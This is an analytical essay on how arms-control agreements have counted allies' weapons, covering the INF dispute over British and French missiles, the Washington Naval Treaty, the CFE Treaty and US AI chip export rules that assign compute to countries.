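A warhead rule, which looked like a Soviet concession in 1983, could also have let the Soviet force grow. The 512 warheads that Trident might give Britain, plus the 592 that Schroeder expected France to have on its submarines by 1996, would have justified 368 SS-20s, compared with the 243 the Soviet Union had facing Europe at the time. Andropov offered to go lower if Britain and France reduced their arsenals, but Lothar Ruehl, a senior West German defense official, noted that if this process were carried to its conclusion, both countries would have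 to give up all their strategic nuclear weapons.

Reagan had meanwhile proposed an interim solution in March 1983. The United States would deploy fewer missiles than planned if the Soviet Union cut its warheads worldwide to the same number, with no allowance for British and French missiles. The Soviets refused. Andropov made their last significant public move in August, when he said he would destroy the 81 SS-20s above his limit of 162. Until then the Soviets had talked of moving surplus missiles east of the Urals, from where they could have driven them back. The first American missiles arrived in November, and on November 23 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

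### Equal security and the replies to it

The Soviet Union justified its offers by a principle it called "equal security", which entitled it to match all the nuclear forces aimed at it, whoever owned them. Soviet writers traced the principle to a 1961 joint American and Soviet statement that disarmament should give no state "or group of states" a military advantage. Brezhnev had compared the Soviet position to the American reaction when Soviet missiles appeared in Cuba. Soviet authors answered the objection that British and French forces were small by citing a 1980 British defense paper, which said those forces could inflict colossal losses.

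The Soviet argument has some merit. A Soviet planner had to worry about a warhead heading for Moscow whether it came from a British submarine or an American one, and the United States had no comparable set of nuclear-armed neighbors. Schroeder objects that the principle would entitle the Soviet Union to as many weapons as the United States, Britain, France and China combined, and so to superiority over each of them. She also objects that it would reward Moscow for having made so many enemies, but this point is weaker because a treaty has to deal with threats however they arose. The principle also fails when a third power threatens both parties and each insists on matching the other plus that third power, because no pair of numbers can satisfy them both.

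Washington answered, as it had in SALT, that it could negotiate only over its own weapons, and Reagan was still saying so in 1985. Andropov's offer limited American and Soviet missiles and used the British and French arsenals only to set the Soviet number, so Washington's reply answered a demand to limit allied forces that the offer did not make. Soviet officials said repeatedly that they wanted Washington to take those arsenals into account, not to negotiate them away.

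The Americans had stronger arguments about the offer's consequences. It would have left West Germany facing 162 SS-20s with no comparable American missiles in Europe, and neither Britain nor France promised to use its submarines on West Germany's behalf. The count was also selective, since it included Western submarine missiles but, as the political scientist David Yost pointed out, left out Soviet medium-range aircraft.

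Britain and France said their missiles did not belong in these talks because they were strategic weapons of last resort. The Soviet Union had also called them strategic until about 1980, but reclassified them as medium-range when medium-range weapons became the subject. Roy Dean, a former Foreign Office official, observed that the 1972 Soviet statement had implicitly put British submarines in the same class as American and Soviet ones.

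The British sometimes argued from range too, citing the SALT threshold of 5,500 kilometers. This was a mistake, because Polaris had a range of only about 4,600 kilometers and the French missiles had less. The better argument was that SALT had counted missiles on modern submarines as strategic whatever their range. President François Mitterrand of France said in a 1983 interview that two foreign countries would be disposing of French submarine missiles in a negotiation that did not cover their own.

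Both governments also said their forces were already about as small as a deterrent could be, but neither ruled out counting them later. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told *Time* in 1983 that British weapons might have to count if the superpowers made massive cuts. Britain also wanted limits on missile defenses, which could make a small force useless, and France wanted progress on conventional and chemical weapons as well. These conditions were demanding enough to postpone the question indefinitely, which suited two countries in the middle of expensive modernization programs.

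In April 1982, Britain's ambassador in Moscow suggested that British and Soviet experts compare their figures on the nuclear balance. London, which already refused to negotiate, rejected this too, partly for fear that it might draw British systems into the talks. Barton shows that the same fear shaped Britain's attitude to the zero option. British officials privately hoped it would never come about, but supported it in public because they depended on Washington to keep the British deterrent out of the negotiations.

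### How independent the two forces were

Britain had bought its Polaris missiles from the United States under a 1962 agreement, but built the submarines and warheads itself. The agreement assigned the force to NATO and its targeting plans, except when Britain judged that its "supreme national interests" were at stake. American planners in Nebraska allocated the targets for NATO missions, and Britain kept a separate list. The United States could neither order nor veto a British launch.

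Britain controlled the use of its force but depended on the United States to supply and renew it. To get the newer Trident II, Thatcher needed a promise from Reagan, which he gave in March 1982. Polaris would have counted as American under a rule based on which country made the missiles, and as British under a rule based on who owned them or had the authority to fire them. Moscow reasonably suspected that Britain would do nothing in peacetime to endanger this relationship, but that does not settle whether a prime minister would wait for Washington's approval after an attack on Britain.

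The French claim was stronger because France made its own missiles, warheads and submarines, and kept them outside NATO's military command. But France still belonged to the alliance, and Soviet writers liked to quote its defense minister, Charles Hernu, who said in 1983 that France obeyed all the alliance's rules. France had also accepted more American help than it publicly admitted. Zubenko describes cooperation in the 1970s on sonar, small reactors and intelligence about Soviet submarine patrols. But the French force did not depend on this help the way Britain's depended on American missiles.

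The independence of the British and French missiles mattered less to the dispute than either side's rhetoric suggests. Gromyko said in 1983 that they were part of the common forces of the Atlantic alliance. This was false of France's command arrangements and half true of Britain's, but it was plainly right about which side the missiles would be on in a war. The Soviets were describing where the missiles would land, while Western governments were describing who could order a launch.

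### From Reykjavik to February 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, first tried to bypass the United States by offering Britain and France direct talks that October. He conceded that it "stands to reason" that France would not let others discuss its forces without it. In January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. In the first stage, the two superpowers would remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, while Britain and France stopped adding to their arsenals and the United States stopped transferring missiles to other countries.

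At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev dropped the demand for compensation for British and French missiles. He and Reagan came close to agreeing to remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe and to keep 100 warheads each outside it. But the offer was part of a package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile defense, and the summit collapsed over that restriction. Soviet spokesmen then returned to their earlier conditions, including the demand for compensation. On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate INF agreement "without delay". Two days later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, confirmed that Moscow no longer asked for compensation in these talks, though he said London and Paris would eventually have to join the disarmament process.

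Schroeder thinks the claim was always a tactic to keep American missiles out of Europe. The record of the talks partly supports her. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a private compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe, with SS-20s for the Soviets and slower cruise missiles for the Americans, and it made no allowance for British and French forces. In November 1983 they discussed another formula, under which each side would give up 572 warheads and leave the British and French forces for later. Each man afterwards said the other had proposed it. The analyst Leon Sigal concluded that negotiators who thought the issue vital would not have behaved this way.

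This evidence is good but not conclusive. Moscow and Washington both rejected the 1982 compromise, and Soviet leaders could in any case have reasoned that a monopoly on ballistic missiles made up for the British and French missiles.

By 1986 the claim had also become a disadvantage for the Soviet Union. Before the American missiles arrived, it gave Moscow a reason to keep SS-20s while the United States had no equivalent. Afterwards, Moscow could get rid of the Pershing IIs only by accepting zero missiles itself, which was incompatible with insisting on a right to 162. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying the Soviet missiles had been a mistake because it allowed the Americans to install Pershing IIs, which he compared to a gun held to the head. His wish to remove them seems the best explanation of why he gave up the claim at Reykjavik.

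It is also the part of the "peace through strength" account that holds up. Wittner recounts in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that George Bush and some historians credited the whole American nuclear buildup with producing the disarmament treaties. Gorbachev and his advisers denied that American power had intimidated them, though they would be reluctant to admit it if it had. But one can accept that 108 missiles changed Soviet calculations without believing that the whole buildup did.

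Gorbachev also seems to have stopped fearing Britain and France. According to Zubenko, he told his defense minister in 1987 that "there will be no war with Britain or France" and that removing the medium-range missiles would not change that. The Soviet Union still had thousands of strategic warheads that could reach both countries, so he was giving up very little protection.

To explain why Gorbachev moved in February 1987, Savranskaya and Blanton point to a memorandum of February 25 from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty while Reagan was still in office, he needed a separate INF agreement first, and soon. The Politburo approved the change the next day. Soviet scientists had by then helped persuade Gorbachev that SDI would not work, which made it easier to stop making other agreements depend on it. The decision about British and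 French missiles was older. Akhromeyev's ministry had accepted it at Reykjavik as part of the package, and many officers were unhappy to see Gorbachev concede it separately.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. France kept its 18 silo-based missiles, which were of the type the treaty abolished.

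### The West German Pershing IA

West Germany's missiles did cause trouble in the last months of the talks. It owned 72 Pershing IAs, an older missile with a range of roughly 700 kilometers, and the United States held the nuclear warheads for them. They weren't an issue while the talks covered only longer-range weapons, but in April 1987 Gorbachev agreed to include shorter-range missiles. He even gave up the new SS-23, which the Soviets had tested to only 400 kilometers. By July, the Soviets were proposing to eliminate both classes worldwide, and they wanted the Pershing IAs eliminated too.

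The Soviet case was stronger for the Pershing IA than it had been for Polaris, because Britain could fire its missiles without American permission, while a Pershing IA could not deliver a nuclear strike until the Americans released the warhead. The United States still insisted that the Pershing IAs were a third country's missiles and did not belong in a two-party treaty. Zubenko writes that Britain agreed because it feared a precedent that others could later use against its own forces. France officially took the same position, although Mitterrand himself was willing to have the missiles removed.

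On August 26, 1987, Chancellor Helmut Kohl grudgingly announced that West Germany would dismantle the Pershing IAs and not replace them, once the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated their own missiles under the treaty. Geiger, in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, notes that West Germany was unenthusiastic about the approaching treaty. Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, argues that Kohl was giving in to public opinion and to pressure within his own government, although from outside he appeared to be giving in to the superpowers.

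Kohl's announcement was a national decision outside the treaty. It let Moscow get rid of the missiles and let Washington say that it had not bargained over an ally's weapons, so London avoided a precedent for such bargaining. The same approach would have been much harder to use for Polaris or the French submarines, because West Germany was giving up an aging weapon that it could not fire alone, while Britain and France would have been giving up what they regarded as their final protection. Moscow also had to accept some risk, because West Germany was not a party to the treaty and only Kohl's public promise committed it to scrapping the missiles. West Germany had scrapped them by 1991.

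## Two treaties that counted allies: Washington 1922 and Conventional Forces in Europe 1990

SALT, START and the INF Treaty did not count allied weapons, but two other treaties did. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the British Empire a single allowance of battleships that also covered the navies of its self-governing dominions. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, set equal limits on the tanks and other non-nuclear weapons of NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

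### Five navies and the 5:5:3 ratio

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty on February 6, 1922. It mainly limited capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets a long-term tonnage ceiling for each navy and lists the ships that navy could keep in the meantime.

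| Party | Ceiling (tons) | Ratio | Ships kept at first | Their tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 18 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 22 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 10 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 221,170 (metric) |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 182,800 (metric) |

The limits on aircraft carriers gave the three largest navies the same 5:5:3 proportions (135,000, 135,000 and 81,000 tons).

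The fleets did not match the ratio at first. The ships on the British list weighed 16 percent more in total than those on the American one. Each country could finish two new ships and scrap older ones, but that still left the British 6 percent ahead. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building replacements until November 1931, so the two fleets could not become exactly equal until well into the 1930s.

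### One allowance for the British Empire

The 1922 Washington treaty gave no separate tonnage to Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, which ran their own domestic affairs but shared a king with Britain. The Naval Historical Society of Australia's *On This Day* notes that the Australian navy counted as part of the Royal Navy.

Under this rule, Australia lost its only capital ship, the battle cruiser HMAS *Australia*. The ship displaced 17,055 tonnes, about 3 percent of the tonnage the Empire could keep, and carried eight 12-inch guns. Article II required the Empire to dispose of every capital ship not on its list of 22, and HMAS *Australia* was not on the list. The treaty took effect in August 1923 and allowed 18 months to scrap a ship by sinking it, breaking it up or turning it into a target. According to the Royal Australian Navy's *HMAS Australia (I)*, the navy saved more than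 £30,000 worth of material for its own use, gave fittings worth another £35,000 to universities and technical colleges, and sank the ship off Sydney on April 12, 1924.

The loss was smaller than it sounds. The battle cruiser had always taken a large share of the navy's money and sailors. After the First World War, the navy cut the ship's crew and used it for gunnery and torpedo drill, then put it in reserve by the end of 1921, before the treaty was signed.

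Australia had also signed the treaty. King George V appointed three delegates for the Empire as a whole and separate ones for the four dominions and India. Senator George Pearce signed for Australia and Sir Robert Borden for Canada. Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister, signed twice, the second time for South Africa. Any "Contracting Power" could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, but the Empire was a single contracting power, so no dominion could give notice on its own.

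The treaty listed the Empire's ships by name but did not regulate how the Empire shared out its tonnage. Whether a British or an Australian crew sailed a ship made no difference to the United States or Japan. The treaty did treat parts of the Empire differently where their location mattered. It froze fortifications at Hong Kong and on many British islands in the Pacific, but exempted Australia, New Zealand and the islands off Canada.

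The single total covered only countries that shared a monarch. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, but each had its own ceiling. Their ceilings added up to 840,000 tons against America's 525,000, a ratio of 8:5. A separate treaty, signed during the same conference, ended their alliance.

### Ships for countries outside the treaty

British and American shipyards also built warships for foreign customers. If the treaty had ignored this trade, a party could have built an oversized battleship for a friendly country and borrowed or seized it in a war. In 1914, Britain had taken over two battleships that its yards were building for the Ottoman Empire.

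Four articles dealt with the problem:

- Article XV applied the treaty's limits on the size and guns of each ship to any warship built in a party's territory for an outsider. No aircraft carrier for an outsider could exceed 27,000 tons, although the parties could each build two of up to 33,000 tons for themselves.
- Article XVI required a party to tell the others promptly when a yard signed such a contract and when it laid the keel, and to give them the ship's main dimensions.
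- Article XVII forbade a party at war to use a warship that its yards were building for another country or had not yet delivered.
- Article XVIII forbade a party to give, sell or otherwise transfer any warship to a foreign navy.

These rules were stricter than the ones the United States later accepted in SALT II and START, because Article XVIII had no exception for existing partnerships. But they did not limit how many ships an outsider could order. A British yard could legally have built ten new 35,000-ton battleships for a country outside the treaty, and none would have counted toward any party's ceiling. The other parties would at least have known about them years before they were ready.

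Transfers within the Empire were presumably unaffected, because an Australian navy under the same king was hardly a "foreign" one.

### Equal ceilings for two groups

The CFE Treaty had to count the weapons of sovereign states. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, it was meant to stop either alliance from massing forces for a blitzkrieg. It limited five kinds of weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

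The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) divides the parties into two "groups of States Parties". One was made up of the Soviet Union and five other countries that had signed the Warsaw Pact in 1955, and the other of the 16 members of NATO. Both groups had the same ceilings, and a further rule limited how much any one country could hold. The last column of the table shows the Soviet Union's share of the Eastern total.

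| Weapon | Each group | Any one state | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 13,150 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Negotiators called the limit on a single state the "sufficiency rule" and set it at about a third of what both groups together could have. For tanks, the limit was 13,300 out of 40,000. The shares for aircraft and helicopters were closer to 38 percent. In practice the rule constrained only the Soviet Union, which could still hold about two thirds of its own group's tanks but could not take over its allies' shares.

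The negotiators first wanted to make the combined total of 40,000 tanks binding on everyone. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) explains why they gave this up. If one country had pushed the total over the limit by a single tank, all 22 parties, including the United States, would have been in violation. The negotiators instead moved the total to the preamble as an objective and made each country answerable only for its own share.

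### How each group divided its total

The Eastern countries agreed on their shares in Budapest on November 3, 1990, sixteen days before they signed the main treaty. The *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* (FAS, 1990) limits the Soviet Union to 13,150 tanks, Poland to 1,730, Bulgaria to 1,475, Czechoslovakia to 1,435, Romania to 1,375 and Hungary to 835, for a total of 20,000. A country could raise its share only with the consent of the other interested members. If one country scrapped tanks, the others gained no right to add any.

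NATO's members settled their national shares through the alliance's own procedures, could adjust them later, and also moved weapons among themselves. The White House's *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990) describes how countries with newer equipment would pass some of it to allies, who would destroy older equipment instead. The United States planned to hand over about 2,000 items and did not have to destroy any of its own to meet the ceilings. The Washington treaty had banned transfers to foreign navies because they could undermine a national limit, but a transfer within a CFE group left the group's total unchanged.

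### Counting what was in Europe

A weapon counted if it was in the treaty's area, no matter whose army owned it. An American tank in West Germany counted toward both the Western total and the American share of it, but one in Texas did not count. The treaty had seven exceptions, including weapons in museums, weapons still in the factory, and weapons that crossed the area in seven days or less.

The Soviet Union tried to add another exemption, arguing that tanks and artillery belonging to its naval infantry, coastal defense and some other forces should not count. According to the American analysis in FAS's *Article III*, this dispute held up ratification for several months. In June 1991 Moscow promised to keep its totals, including most of those weapons, within the limits, and accepted separate limits on the weapons of its missile forces.

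Before signing, the Soviet Union moved thousands of weapons east of the Urals, the treaty's boundary, where it did not have to count or destroy them. Moscow later made a separate political pledge about that equipment. The treaty also let a country withdraw if another built up weapons outside the area it covered on a threatening scale.

Limits on smaller zones inside the area kept either group from concentrating its forces. Each group could have only 7,500 tanks in active units in a central zone that covered Germany, the Low Countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The treaty set no zone limits for aircraft and helicopters, because they could move too quickly for anyone to enforce such limits.

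Each country had to accept a certain number of inspections. Allies could have protected one another by using up those quotas with friendly visits, so the treaty limited each country to five inspections a year of any other member of its own group. By January 2008, the parties had carried out more than 5,500 inspections and eliminated over 69,000 weapons under the treaty and related commitments, according to an American fact sheet, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2008).

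### When the Eastern group came apart

The Eastern group was already breaking up when its members signed. East Germany had taken part in the talks but joined West Germany in October 1990, reducing the group from seven countries to six. Hungary and Poland insisted on a line in the preamble affirming every party's right "to be or not to be" in an alliance. The Warsaw Pact ended as a military alliance on March 31, 1991, four months after the signing and well before the treaty took effect.

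The treaty survived because its drafters had defined the groups by naming the countries in them. Neither alliance was a party, so each country's obligations continued even if its alliance dissolved. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states divided the Soviet share at Tashkent on May 15, 1992, according to NTI. Russia took 6,400 tanks, Ukraine 4,080, Belarus 1,800, Moldova 210, and Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia 220 each, which kept the total at 13,150. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took no share and stayed outside the treaty.

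The fixed lists became a problem when countries changed sides. A party could call an emergency conference if another announced that it was leaving its group or joining the other one, but there was no rule for what would then happen to the ceilings. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, their tanks went on counting toward the Eastern total. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. Adding up the permitted tanks by actual alliance shows the effect:

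| | Tanks allowed to NATO members | Tanks allowed to the other parties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1:1 |
| After March 1999 | 23,522 | 16,478 | 1.4:1 |
| After March 2004 | 26,850 | 13,150 | 2:1 |

These figures use the original ceilings and shares, with Czechoslovakia's share split into 957 tanks for the Czech Republic and 478 for Slovakia. The NATO figure for 2004 is more than four times the 6,400 for Russia alone.

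The table exaggerates the military change because it shows treaty limits rather than actual holdings. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States and NATO as a whole held far fewer weapons than their limits allowed. But a treaty that originally set equal limits for two sides now allowed one side twice as many tanks as the other.

The old rules also produced some odd results once Poland was in NATO. Poland still belonged to the Budapest agreement, so it could need Russia's consent to raise its own tank limit. The central zone included both Germany and Poland, so NATO's original members could have moved tanks from Germany to Poland, with Polish consent, without exceeding their zone limit.

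### National and territorial ceilings

The Acronym Institute reports that in December 1996 the parties, by then 30, agreed to negotiate an adapted treaty because one of the two alliances no longer existed. They signed it in Istanbul on November 19, 1999. The White House's *Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1999) describes how the new treaty replaced the groups with two kinds of limit. A national ceiling limited the weapons a country owned in the treaty's area, and a territorial ceiling limited all weapons on its soil, including those of foreign armies.

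Suppose a country had a national ceiling of 1,000 tanks and a territorial ceiling of 1,200. If it kept all 1,000 of its own tanks at home, its allies could station up to 200 there. Each of those 200 would also count toward its owner's national ceiling. These limits would not change if the country joined or left an alliance.

Countries could still transfer parts of their national ceilings to one another by agreement. Russia, for example, gave up the right to 385 weapons to create an allowance for Kazakhstan, which had none.

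The adapted treaty solved much of the problem that NATO's enlargement had caused, but it never took effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* still lists no date of entry into force. All 30 parties had to ratify it. In the accompanying *Final Act of CFE* (FAS copy), they promised to ratify it quickly, but NATO's members decided to wait until Russia had kept the promises it made at Istanbul to withdraw forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia regarded those promises as a separate matter.

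NATO had a reasonable argument, because both versions of the treaty required a host country's consent to foreign troops, and Moldova and Georgia wanted the Russian troops to leave. But the delay left the obsolete group ceilings in force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Russia ratified in 2004, and the State Duma, its lower house of parliament, urged the remaining parliaments to do the same. The only other countries to ratify were Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

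The delay also kept the Baltic states out, because only the adapted version of the 1990 treaty let new countries join. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania entered NATO in 2004, the treaty therefore didn't limit the military equipment that they or their allies could put on their territory.

### How Russia left

On July 14, 2007, Russia gave notice that it would suspend its participation in the treaty after 150 days, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. The treaty required 150 days' notice for withdrawal but did not provide for suspension. Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). Putin began a formal withdrawal in May 2023, and it took effect on November 7. CGTN's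 *Russia officially exits European arms control treaty* (2023) reported that the Budapest agreement of 1990 also lapsed for Russia. The alliance that agreement served, the Warsaw Pact, had ended 32 years earlier.

NATO's members responded by suspending the treaty. Sullivan (2023) announced in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States' Suspension* that the American suspension would begin on December 7. He cited Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty.

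Russia blamed NATO's enlargement, and its foreign ministry accused the allies of "openly circumventing" the group limits, according to Chronicle.lu's *Russia Formally Withdraws from Key Post-Cold War European Armed Forces Treaty*. The tank figures show that this was partly fair as a description of the balance, but the legal charge is weak because the treaty named the members of each group and recognized their right to choose their alliances. The counting problem does not by itself explain the treaty's collapse, since all 30 governments had signed a remedy in 1999. They never applied it because they disagreed about Russian troops in Moldova and Georgia.

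### What made allied weapons countable

Both treaties counted the weapons of countries with close ties that everyone recognized, but those ties took different forms and required different accounting. Britain and the dominions shared a crown and could act as a single treaty partner, so one number was enough. No government could sign for all of NATO or the Warsaw Pact, so each member needed its own share of the group's total and had to be responsible for staying within that share.

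The counted countries also consented to both treaties. Britain and France refused to let the superpowers count their nuclear forces, but the dominions and the European allies all signed, most with good reason. Australia gave up a ship it was already struggling to afford. Hungary and Poland accepted limits on their own armies in exchange for a limit on the Soviet army and a written rule that Soviet troops could stay only with the host country's permission. Several NATO allies got newer American equipment.

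Finally, the parties could find the weapons. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so the Washington treaty could list every ship by name and rely on the parties to report new ones, with no provision for inspections. Tanks were far more numerous and easier to conceal, so counting them under the Conventional Forces in Europe treaty required detailed data exchanges, thousands of inspections and a geographic boundary outside which tanks were exempt from the limits.

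Grouping countries under a shared crown proved a more stable basis for counting than grouping them by alliance. No dominion left the Empire while the Washington treaty was in force, so nobody had to decide who would keep its tonnage. The treaty ended because Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired for all five powers at the end of 1936.

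## US chip export rules that already assign compute to countries

The Washington and CFE treaties counted only the weapons of countries that had agreed to the counting. US export controls already assign AI chips to countries without their agreement. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, has issued three rules that measure compute in TPP and treat it differently depending on where it is, who owns it or who uses it.

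The US government set these controls alone. China accepted none of them, and a treaty could use different definitions. But they show which tests American officials were willing to write into law.

The rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. BIS claims authority over an advanced chip made in a foreign factory if the chip, or the factory's main equipment, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. This covers Nvidia's chips even though Taiwanese factories make them.

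### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule gives two competing aims. Officials wanted companies to build the largest training clusters where there was little risk of theft or diversion, but they also thought other countries needed large numbers of chips to benefit from AI.

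The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a license to send advanced chips to any country and in effect sorted countries into three tiers. The lists and limits below come from that rule.

| Tier | Who was in it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No quota for companies both located and headquartered in the tier |
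| Middle | Everyone else outside the bottom tier | 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| Bottom | China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo | BIS would normally refuse a license |

The middle-tier quota works out to a round number of chips:

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents

Every country in the tier had the same quota, so India's was no larger than Luxembourg's. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice as much. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would deny further applications.

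The top tier did not match US alliances. It left out 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27, but included Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier with countries that had no American alliance at all. A treaty that used this list to decide whose compute counted as American would therefore produce a very different total from one that used NATO membership.

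The quotas also covered fewer chips than they appeared to. BIS described them as limits on a country's installed base, but it planned to count only chips it licensed from 2025 onward, so no one would have had to inventory older ones. A single buyer could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and the count would have left those chips out too.

The treatment of approved data-center companies created a much larger gap. A company approved to build in a particular country got its own allocation there, which didn't count toward the country's quota. The allocation started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) in early 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. A country with a basic quota of 50,000 could therefore have had about 370,000 H100-equivalents by 2027 with one approved company, or 690,000 with two.

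BIS asked these companies to show that their chips had stayed in the approved country. One way it suggested was to measure how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. Since a signal cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chips are close. Approved companies also had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each facility. The US government had therefore at least sketched the kind of checks that a treaty counting compute by location would need.

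### The share an American company could build abroad

Companies headquartered in the top tier could apply for a broader approval that let them build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. In exchange they had to keep the distribution of their chips within fixed percentages. For an American company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s, the limits would have been:

| Where the chips are | Maximum share of the company's total | Maximum in H100-equivalents |
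|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the top tier | 25% | 250,000 |
| In any one country outside the top tier | 7% | 70,000 |

The rule measured what share of the advanced AI computing power owned by a company, its subsidiaries and its parent companies was in a given place. It therefore combined an ownership test with a location test. To use its full 25 percent, a company had to spread those chips over at least four countries, because three countries at 7 percent each come to only 21 percent.

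These limits were ratios, so a company could place more chips abroad if it built more at home. To put 100,000 H100s in one middle-tier country, it needed about 1.43 million in total (100,000 ÷ 0.07). An American company that obeyed the 50 percent limit would have had at least half its compute in the United States, so the amount of its compute counted as American under the ownership test could have been at most twice the amount under the location test. A twofold gap is still large, but negotiators would have known that it was the maximum.

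BIS also restricted how the chips could be used. An approved company could not train a highly advanced model outside the top tier without permission, or rent out its chips for that purpose to a customer headquartered outside that tier. It could rent them out to run finished models. The distinction makes sense as a security measure, but if a treaty adopted it, someone would have to know what each customer was doing with the chips.

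### Objections and withdrawal

Chip and AI executives said the rule would stifle development, and European Union officials feared it would limit their access to chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The officials had reason to worry, because most EU members were in the middle tier.

BIS answered both complaints in the rule itself. It argued that chips could be stolen or diverted even from a trustworthy buyer in an allied country with strong export controls. It also accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, so it let them put up to half their compute outside the United States.

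Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) says this came amid protests from industry and American partners and allies. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS rescinded most of it. Because BIS never enforced it, there is no record of whether officials could have kept an accurate count for each country or whether companies would have stayed within their percentages.

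### The 2:1 cap on sales of the H200

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), contains a ratio between China and the United States. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licenses to send chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. The rule replaced that policy with a case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory speed.

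An exporter that wants this review has to show, among other things, that exports of the product to China and Macau will come to no more than half of what customers in the United States have received for use there. Both totals are in TPP, and they have to be for the same product:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped for use in the United States

This is a ratio of cumulative flows. The American total covers the period from the product's first shipment to commercial customers in the United States to the date of the license application. If American customers take 600,000 H200s in the first year, 400,000 in the second and none in the third because they have moved to a newer chip, the American total for an application filed at the end of the third year is still 1 million.

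| Year | Shipped for US use that year | US total so far | Most that China could have received by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

If nothing went to China in the first two years, exporters could still apply to send 500,000 chips in the third, whereas a yearly cap would have allowed none that year. The cumulative cap helps an exporter whose American customers upgrade sooner than its Chinese ones. Chinese customers have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, which the cap would allow only after American customers had received more than 4 million.

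The 2:1 figure is a poor measure of the overall balance of compute, because it applies to one product at a time. For example, American customers might receive 1 million H100-equivalents in the form of H200s and another 4 million in newer chips that BIS does not let China buy, while Chinese customers receive 500,000 in H200s and 500,000 in chips made in China. The H200 sales would be exactly at the cap, but the two countries would have added compute at a ratio of 5:1. If China made 2 million instead of 500,000, the ratio would be 2:1, but the exporter would still file the same paperwork.

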